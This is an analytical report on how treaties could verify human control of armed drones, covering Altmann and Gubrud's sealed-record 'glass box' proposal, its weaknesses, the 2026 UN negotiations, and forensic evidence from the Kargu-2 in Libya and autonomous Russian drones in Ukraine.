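Examining the hardware wouldn't show whether a human controls the weapon, because a drone that waits for an operator's command differs only in software from one that attacks by itself. Inspectors could in principle search the software for a hidden autonomous mode, but Altmann (2024) argues in *Verification Is Possible* that this would fail. Armed forces would consider it much too intrusive, and even a clean result would prove little, because technicians could load a different version after the inspectors left.

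The US National Security Commission on AI, which finished its work in 2021, judged arms control of AI-enabled weapons to be "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for technical ways to verify future agreements. Altmann, a physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, largely accepts this judgment for checks made before an attack, but argues that inspectors could find out afterwards whether a person had controlled the attack. States could then check what a rival's drone had done, even though they would still not know everything it could do.

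A good method may not be enough to win over governments. Altmann recalls that some have used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing arms control. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 after a debate in which verification was a major issue. The US National Academies then published reports on the technical questions in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty.

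### What an attack would leave behind

Altmann worked out the method with Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton, for the expert group ICRAC. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a treaty under which a person must select every target of a robotic weapon and decide on every attack. Remotely controlled drones would remain legal. So would some defences against incoming missiles and shells, as long as a person supervised them and they waited for a human decision whenever time allowed.

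For each attack, the army would keep a record containing:

- the video and other data on the operator's screen, starting just before the operator selects the target;
- a second video that shows the operator's hands on the controls;
- the commands that the console received;
- codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps stored in physical keys without which the weapon doesn't work.

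A device at the console then seals the record with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute by running a file through a published formula. SHA-256, a common formula, turns any file, from a single word to a two-hour video, into 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing one pixel of the video would alter its fingerprint just as thoroughly. There is no publicly known way to make a second video with the same fingerprint or to reconstruct the video from the fingerprint.

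The device stores the hash with the time, a pair that Gubrud and Altmann call a "use of force identifier". They call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to everyone. A second glass box, on the drone, detects a missile launch and stores the time with a hash of the drone's own data. The console also sends its identifier to the drone's box by radio, as later proof that the two were in contact.

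An international treaty body would collect the hashes on regular visits and check that the boxes still worked. Altmann has since added the option of downloading the hashes from a national server through a secure channel. The army would keep each record until the treaty body asked for it.

### One engagement, from command to challenge

In this invented case, a drone fires a missile at a truck in May 2031.

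| Time | Event | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May, 14:01:51 | The operator selects the truck on the screen | Both videos, in the army's own storage |
| 14:02:10 | The operator gives the command to attack | A hash and the time, in the console's glass box |
| 14:02:11 | The missile leaves the drone | A second hash and the time, in the drone's glass box, which also receives the console's identifier |
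| 12 June | Inspectors visit the base | Copies of the hashes and times, with the treaty body |
| 9 November | A neighbouring state says that software chose the target | A request for the army's record |
| 2 December | The army hands over the record | A new hash, which the inspectors compute and compare |

If the new hash matches the old one, the inspectors have the same file that the console sealed in May. If the army has cut three seconds in which a child walks past the truck, the hashes won't match, and the army has to explain why. The command should also come before the launch, and here it came a second before. If the two clocks agreed, a launch at 14:02:09 would mean that the missile left before anyone at that console had ordered it to.

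Altmann wants the treaty body to wait several months, until a record no longer affects the fighting, though he thinks this would rarely take much longer than a year. The treaty body could choose attacks to examine at random or in response to a challenge. He suggests two warning signs: reactions that seem too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could handle. The treaty body could also collect witness statements and search the internet.

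Random checks could be fairly effective. Suppose an army seals records of 2,000 attacks in a year, and 40 of those attacks had no real operator. If inspectors open 50 records, they have a 64% chance of drawing at least one of the 40. If they open 150, the chance is about 96%. They would still have to recognise that the record was bad.

### Forged, missing and destroyed records

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start. An army could let software choose the target and have a soldier press the button on camera, or it could feed the glass box a generated video of an operator's hands.

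Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, so they propose making the evidence hard to forge. The videos, commands and identity codes must be consistent with each other, and their times must match those from the drone. The army would also have to prepare any forgery in advance, because the console seals the record within moments of the attack, before anyone knows whether it will be questioned. Forging records of thousands of attacks by hand would also take many accomplices, and the proposed treaty would make soldiers responsible for reporting violations.

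This argument works well against occasional lying, but less well against a state that automates the forgery with software that flies the drone and produces matching footage every time. Video generation has improved a great deal since 2013. Altmann lists cheating and ways to counter it among the questions that researchers still need to study systematically.

If someone bypasses the console but leaves the drone's glass box running, the box will record a launch with no identifier, and inspectors will find it at the next download. But if someone also unplugs the box, or never registered the drone, there will be no hash. Random checks would miss the attack however many records inspectors opened, because the checks draw only from sealed records. Someone outside the army would have to notice the strike and connect it to a state, perhaps by examining wreckage without the user's cooperation. The missing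 hash would then be strong evidence of a breach.

An army might also erase an entry before the inspectors arrive. Tamper-evident logs commonly guard against this by including the hash of each entry in the next one, though Gubrud and Altmann's sketch doesn't. If the army deletes entry 17, the hash stored in entry 18 won't match entry 16. Someone with full control of the box could hide the deletion by recomputing the hashes from entry 18 onwards, but only until the treaty body has collected a later hash. The army might have six months to do this if inspectors visit twice a year, but only a day if the treaty body downloads the hashes daily.

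The scheme is harder to apply to weapons that destroy themselves. The hypothetical loitering munition, for example, would destroy its glass box when it struck. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This saves the record, but because both hashes now come from the station, one is no longer much of a check on the other.

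The record also ends when the radio link does. Suppose the operator approves a truck at 14:02:10, jamming cuts the link at 14:02:14, and the munition hits something at 14:02:31. The sealed record proves that somebody approved a target, but the last 17 seconds are missing, so it can't prove that the munition hit the same one. An army that wanted its munitions to choose their own targets could blame jamming every time, and often there would have been some. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to work out rules for weapons of this kind.

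### Operators who don't look

The seal can't detect an operator who approves everything, and the Patriot cases showed that even a trained crew's approval can be meaningless. But it would preserve much better evidence than an ordinary log, because inspectors could see what was on the screen, how long it was there and what the operator did.

Inspectors would probably need more than one record to judge whether an operator had meaningful control. The sealed record begins just before the operator selects the target, so a two-second approval might follow ten minutes of careful watching that the record omits. It might also be the operator's sixtieth approval that day. Inspectors would want to see the operator's previous 50 records, and the treaty would have to let them request records of attacks that nobody had challenged.

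Gubrud and Altmann give inspectors a very strict standard. The commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's target recognition or on preprocessed data, and must otherwise hold fire. They also suggest that the operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select a target, if there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. A commander who trusted a box that software had drawn around a truck would break the rule, even if the sealed record were accurate and intact. Few armies seem likely to accept this standard, since most modern sensors process their data before anyone sees it.

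### Secrecy and cost

Gubrud and Altmann assume that states will accept the inspections and devices only if these reveal strictly limited information. They write that a thief who stole the treaty body's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That describes the hashes, but the thief could also read the times stored beside them. An enemy who learned that one base had fired 40 times on Monday night and not at all since would know something useful about its ammunition or its crews. Encrypting the times until an inquiry begins would reduce the problem.

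Opening a record is more delicate, because the state is supposed to reveal only selected details, but inspectors can check a single hash only against the complete file. A standard cryptographic technique avoids this problem. The console would hash each part of the record separately, mixing in a random number so that nobody could guess short entries such as names, and then hash the list of hashes. To show the operator's screen but hide the drone's position, the army would hand over the video, its random number and only the hashes of the other parts. The inspectors could then confirm that the video belonged to the sealed record. The video would still reveal how sharp the drone's camera was, which could remain sensitive for years.

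The army could also refuse to hand over its records. Altmann expects states to give their records to the treaty body because they will want to show that they have complied, but he leaves open whether they would also show them to the public. Without an agreed penalty for refusing the inspectors, a state with something to hide would cite secrecy and withhold its records.

He expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks and the hashing software exists. That is plausible for a large drone with a proper ground station. But a soldier flying a cheap quadcopter from a trench has no second camera pointed at his hands, and a sealed box on each drone could add noticeably to its price.

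### Banning armed drones instead

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would avoid most of these problems, and Altmann thinks it would be the best option for security and verification. Inspectors would look for a bomb bay, a machine gun or hard points (the fittings under the wings or body that hold weapons), and wouldn't need to know anything about the software. Most such vehicles also have no room for a crew, so inspectors could easily tell them from piloted ones.

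The test suits large aircraft better than small ones. A loitering munition carries its warhead inside its body. Soldiers can fit a grenade to a commercial quadcopter in a few minutes, so an inspector who found a shed full of unarmed quadcopters would learn little. The ban would also outlaw drones whose operators choose each target carefully, which most supporters of human control don't want.

Altmann himself considers the option lost. In 2024 he counted around 40 countries with armed drones and thought none would give them up soon. He thought a ban on autonomous attacks was more realistic because armies didn't yet depend on weapons that search an area for targets, but he warned that this opportunity might last only a few years. It may already be ending. Digi.no reported in August 2026 that Ukrainian experts had examined the wreck of one of the Russian drones suspected of attacking autonomously.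 The drone killed three people at a petrol station in July.

Some procedures from conventional arms control would still help verify a narrower ban. States exchange photographs of their main types of weapon, and details such as a tank's weight and the calibre of its gun, under the Vienna Document, and did so under a 1990 treaty on forces in Europe that is now defunct. Altmann would extend this exchange to remotely controlled weapons and include their size. He also wants observers at military exercises, who could count the operators and see what the drones do when the link fails. He would rather have the treaty body run the inspections, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does, than have states inspect each other.

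Exercises might reveal a secret programme before any attack. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need large-scale testing, which is difficult to hide. This is probably still true of a fleet of combat aircraft, but an army at war can test a new recognition model on cheap drones at the front, where no observer is watching.

### The UN talks after November 2026

None of this is under discussion in Geneva yet. The review conference in November 2026 told the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons to "elaborate" an instrument, without saying whether it should be legally binding. The group will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 March 2027, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It will then recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The United States had asked for a non-binding document,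 with a first version by the end of 2029. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a draft protocol within a year. Løvold reports that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped from the mandate in the last hours, after Russia objected.

The group will start from "elements" that it agreed on 4 September 2026 and that the conference endorsed. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), did not provide for international inspections or impose a duty to record attacks. It said states should carry out their own legal reviews of new weapons, and of changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects and engages targets. They could share their review practices if they wished. The draft also required states to have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that might violate the laws of war.

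Accounts of the final elements suggest that delegates added no outside checks. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a September meeting, the group's chair lists human control, risk reduction and accountability among the contents but does not mention any form of verification. Russia said at the same meeting that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day of the expert talks, Türkiye said for the record that each state would conduct its own legal reviews and that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data. This was only Türkiye's interpretation, but the elements appear to leave checking to each state.

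The text also lost some of its content during negotiations. Under the 2025 draft, states were not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that they couldn't use lawfully. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing the day before the group finished, because delegations couldn't agree on whether it should use "shall" or "should". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion and that Armenia regretted the lack of any reference to the risks of transferring these weapons.

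The agreed definition makes verification harder still. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it as covering a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention. The chair stressed that a system's capability matters, whatever its designers intended, so the hypothetical munition would probably qualify even with its confirmation step on. But the elements also exclude cases in which people choose the specific target and the time of attack, so the munition's owner could argue that it falls outside the definition whenever an operator approves each strike. In either case, outsiders would have to know what the software can do, and Altmann says they can't verify that.

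EJIL: Talk! points out that in a military network, one sensor may find a target, a separate computer may confirm it and a third system may attack it, and the combination can change from one strike to the next. Glass boxes on the console and the drone would seal a record of the final steps, but they would hold no record of a server that had chosen the target an hour earlier unless the treaty covered that server too.

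A treaty without inspections could still do some good. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, neither of which has any compliance measures. But an army gives up little by not blinding people, and the injuries would be hard to hide. Autonomous attack could give it a large advantage, and the damage looks the same whether or not an operator approved the attack. Campaigners might provide some of the missing verification, as they do for landmines and cluster munitions, where a non-governmental monitor has become the main independent check on compliance.

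Supporters of a stricter treaty could also leave the Geneva process, where a single state can block a decision. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on an instrument, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the five. A separate treaty could set up an inspection body without the consent of those three states, but its inspectors would have no access to their drones.

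### A design without a prototype

Thirteen years after Gubrud and Altmann's proposal, nobody appears to have tested glass boxes on real weapons. Altmann calls for simulations and then hardware trials with the help of governments. He suggests following the example of projects such as Britain and Norway's study of how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads.

Recent work around the UN talks has mostly been about law and policy. In 2025 the expert group's chair submitted a background paper on human judgement and control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops in which delegates applied the laws of war to invented battlefield scenarios. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI presented a report on buying military AI responsibly. According to a summary of that event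 by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, armies specify during procurement how people and machines should interact. Adding the recorders at that stage would cost an army much less than refitting a fleet.

Altmann suggests that states could start before any treaty exists by voluntarily depositing their hashes with a trusted intermediary. If someone later accused an army of an autonomous attack, the intermediary could confirm that the army's record was authentic. The army would still decide which records to show, so people would have good reason to doubt a government that showed only the records that helped its case.

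## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya: judging human control after an attack

When an army refuses to open its records, or never kept any, outsiders have to judge human control from what an attack leaves behind. The best-known case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that may have attacked retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020 without an operator choosing the targets. More than six years later, nobody has publicly established whether it did.

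STM, a Turkish state-owned company, makes the Kargu-2, a four-rotor loitering munition. In the Libyan civil war, Turkey backed the Government of National Accord in Tripoli against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. Libya was under a UN arms embargo, and a panel of experts investigated breaches for the Security Council.

### Two sentences in a 548-page report

The claim comes from two sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). In the first, about the Tripoli government's offensive of spring 2020, the Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops and "remotely engaged" them. In the second, it wrote that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a true "fire, forget and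 find" capability.

Neither sentence establishes that a Kargu-2 chose a target. The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out the attacks, and a drone that doesn't require a data link may still have been using one. The word "find" does suggest that the drones searched for targets themselves. But the Panel gave no date, place or number of launches for any Kargu-2 attack, and did not identify who had programmed the drones.

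The second sentence has no footnote. An earlier note lists sources for the Panel's account of the whole campaign, including confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses and social media commentary. A reader can't tell whether a confidential source watched the launches or only repeated a sales brochure.

The Panel had little reason to investigate further, because its job was to establish whether Turkey had broken the embargo. Its table of violations lists the transfer of the Kargu-2, identified on 27 May 2020, and names Turkey as responsible. Turkey would have been responsible for the transfer even if an operator had steered every drone by hand.

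The Panel did not attribute any death to the Kargu-2 either. The "significant casualties" mentioned in the next paragraph of its report refer to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. Some press coverage went further, such as Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. Soldiers under drone attack may well have died, but that is an inference.

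### The Turkish replies

Ismail Demir, who then headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied the account. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that Turkey could "technologically" field such a capability, but that its armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order and never attacked a target they had not fully identified. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel until the drone strikes. According to The EurAsian Times, he said the drone used autonomy only for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart.

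Both men said a human gives the order, but neither statement establishes what happened in Libya. Demir described the procedure of the Turkish armed forces, but the Panel did not say whether Turks or Libyans had launched the drones. Güleryüz was talking about his product, and a manufacturer may not know how a customer used it. He also claimed less for the drone than his company's marketing did. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reported that, according to STM, the Kargu uses machine learning to select and engage targets.

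In a video that the manufacturer, STM (2025), released at an Istanbul arms fair, six Kargus detect a mock vehicle and a group of people, then split up, three diving at each. The video is evidence of what the Kargu could do in 2025, but not of how a unit used an earlier version in 2020. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone specialist quoted in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), said that the weapon could attack autonomously, but that nobody knew whether an operator had used it that way against people.

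Even if an attack were proven to be autonomous, people could still disagree about whether it was under human control. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* treats programming the mission as a form of human control, much as the Dutch government does. On that view, an investigator would also need to know what geographic and time limits the operator had set.

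### Evidence that needs no cooperation

Much like Altmann, Kallenborn argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) that arms control for autonomous weapons should focus on their use rather than their production. Investigators would examine attacks during or after the event, and other states would punish violations. Most of the evidence investigators would use does not depend on the attacker's help, unlike the sealed records Altmann proposes. The essay draws on "Sherlock Drone", a RUSI Journal paper by Kallenborn and Plichta.

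Recovered drones may hold flight logs, images and video. A log that records an approval just before the final dive would be good evidence that somebody approved the attack, but not that they looked at the target first. The absence of a recorded approval is weaker evidence that the drone attacked autonomously, because it may not have been designed to store commands. Video might show the drone turning from an empty road towards a truck, but not whether an operator or the software controlled the turn.

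The radio equipment can reveal more. If a drone has no means of receiving commands, nobody can have approved or cancelled its attack after launch. Examiners would have to rule out a fibre-optic cable, which some drones in Ukraine use instead of radio. They would also have to rule out a preset route, because a drone without a receiver can still fly to a target that an officer chose and entered as coordinates before launch.

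A working receiver proves much less. Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft switched to AI when they lost their signal (Business Insider, *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*). The Kargu-2 has a manual mode, so its wreckage would presumably include a receiver whichever mode the operator had used. The best physical clue in Kallenborn's list would therefore have helped little in Libya.

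An AI chip is weak evidence that a drone attacked autonomously, because many drones use one only to track a target that a person picked. Suppose investigators recover 100 drones, 20 of which chose their own targets. If 19 of those 20 and 48 of the other 80 carry an AI chip, then only 28% of the drones with a chip (19 of 67) chose their own targets, compared with 3% of those without one (1 of 33).

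These invented figures fit Kallenborn's view that a missing chip is strong evidence against autonomy, but that view holds only for weapons that need to recognise images. The Panel's list of arms sent to Libya also includes the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that can find a target by itself without a modern AI chip, because it searches for radar signals and dives at their source.

Altmann's two warning signs, inhumanly fast reactions and swarms too complex for their operators, are also on Kallenborn's list. But someone has to record these signs during the attack, and a quick correction in the last second may be ordinary guidance. A slow reaction doesn't show that a human was in control, since software can be programmed to delay. Even a swarm of 200 drones could be following preset routes. If a convoy scattered and the drones divided the trucks among themselves, that would be stronger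 evidence of autonomy. The Panel published neither reaction times nor the number of drones for the Kargu-2.

An intercepted order to attack without confirmation would be the strongest evidence of intent, if investigators could match it to a particular strike. But governments that intercept such orders usually want to protect their methods, so the public might get only another reference to confidential sources. Military doctrine and training manuals can make a claim more or less plausible, but they can't show what one unit did.

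### Getting at the data

Drones that hit their targets mostly destroy themselves, so investigators tend to examine the ones that crashed, failed to explode or were shot down. Those may have run different software from the drones that hit their targets. Sophisticated military drones may also have self-destruct devices to keep their contents from an enemy.

*A Comprehensive Forensic Framework for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Investigations* reports that encrypted storage and proprietary file systems make traditional forensic tools inadequate even for a consumer drone, the DJI Mavic 3 Classic. If analysts can't read a drone's memory, they can still photograph its circuit boards, but they lose the data most likely to show how it selected a target.

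Investigators also need a chain of custody, a record of who has held the evidence since its recovery. Soldiers who find a wreck may remove its battery or other useful parts, so a missing antenna is weak evidence of how the drone was controlled. INTERPOL has published a framework for first responders and forensic specialists who deal with drone incidents. Its methods are easier to follow after a crash at an airport than under fire, and in war the attacker's enemy usually holds the wreck and has a motive to tamper with it. Photographs taken where the drone fell, a prompt copy of its memory and analysis by a second laboratory would all make the findings more credible.

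### Drones recovered in Ukraine

Investigators have had far more material from the war in Ukraine than they had from Libya. Most of the published findings come from Ukraine's military intelligence directorate and from specialists who work with the Ukrainian armed forces. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) and Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* summarise some of them. Bondar's CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), adds interviews and Russian sources. Meduza (2026) relays a New York Times investigation of a strike in July 2026.

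| Russian drone | What examiners found | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Orion (Bondar) | No advanced onboard computing | An operator flew it |
| Shahed, June 2025 (Frontliner) | Camera, AI module and radio control | Either a person or software could have chosen the target |
| V2U, June 2025 (Long War Journal) | AI module, camera, and a mobile-network router with a Ukrainian SIM card | Software may choose targets, but an operator can take over |
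| V2U, April 2026 (Bondar) | AI computer, but no parts for operator control | Nobody could approve the attack in flight |
| Molniya, July 2026 (Meduza) | Video cameras, but no antennas for contact with an operator | Nobody could approve the attack in flight |

The two descriptions of the V2U conflict on the most important point, whether an operator could fly it manually. Ukrainian intelligence said in 2025 that an operator could do so over a mobile network, but Bondar reports that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts for this. Russia may have removed the router from later batches, since photographs show that the design kept changing. Whatever the reason, investigators can't assume that all V2Us had the same controls, and a finding from one wreck may not apply to the strike they are trying to explain.

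Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, based on the drones' hardware and on behaviour that includes independent target selection and group flights in which they seem to recognise each other by coloured markings. In May 2025 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people near a market. If software chose those targets, it may have mistaken civilians for soldiers, or its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles, which both armies use. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that it is unclear what the drones have been trained to engage. Investigators might be able to find out from a readable copy of the recognition model, but not from a circuit board.

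The strike of 6 July 2026 is better documented. A Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Andrew Kramer of The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system, rather than a human pilot, had guided the drone. According to The Insider's summary of the findings, operators had directed it to that station, and the software chose a target only in the final stretch. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone hit a nearby building.

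If that account is right, nobody could have stopped the attack after launch, but people had chosen what to attack. Calling the drone "fully autonomous" obscures that decision, which matters a great deal if the station was a civilian target. Nobody could have learned of that decision from the missing antennas. Ukraine also has an interest in the result, so an examination by a laboratory outside the country would be valuable.

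### What a supplier could learn, and when

Forensic analysis can trace parts very well. Bondar counts 705 AI-relevant components in Russian drones and attributes 57% of the processors to American companies. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the Nvidia minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. An exporting state could use the same kind of tracing to learn that a buyer had passed on its weapons, which would fill some gaps in an inventory of exported arms.

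An enemy laboratory that recovered a munition would have a harder time learning whether the buyer had removed human control. In the invented European case, the army's 2032 update let the munition strike without waiting for approval but did not change the hardware. The laboratory would find the same working receiver and AI chip as in the original design, and could detect the change only by examining the software.

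The supplier has an advantage over other investigators because it may hold the original code and the decryption keys, which would let it compare the recovered code with what it delivered. A grant agreement or sale contract could require the manufacturer to keep both for as long as the weapon is in service. The funder would still need access to the wreck, and the country that recovered it might not want to share it.

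The delays before disclosure vary widely. The findings on the Zaporizhzhia strike became public after seven weeks, but the wreckage was in a Ukrainian city and experts were already looking for such drones. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U about four months after its first known use. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, in which ten drones reportedly cut their communications and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The test became public only about two years later, in June 2026, through a drone developer, and Ukraine has not confirmed it.

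A funder that relies on evidence recovered after an attack would usually learn of a missing confirmation step only after people had died, and perhaps after its right to recover the grant had expired. The funder also could not tell from recovered software whether an operator had approved every target without looking.
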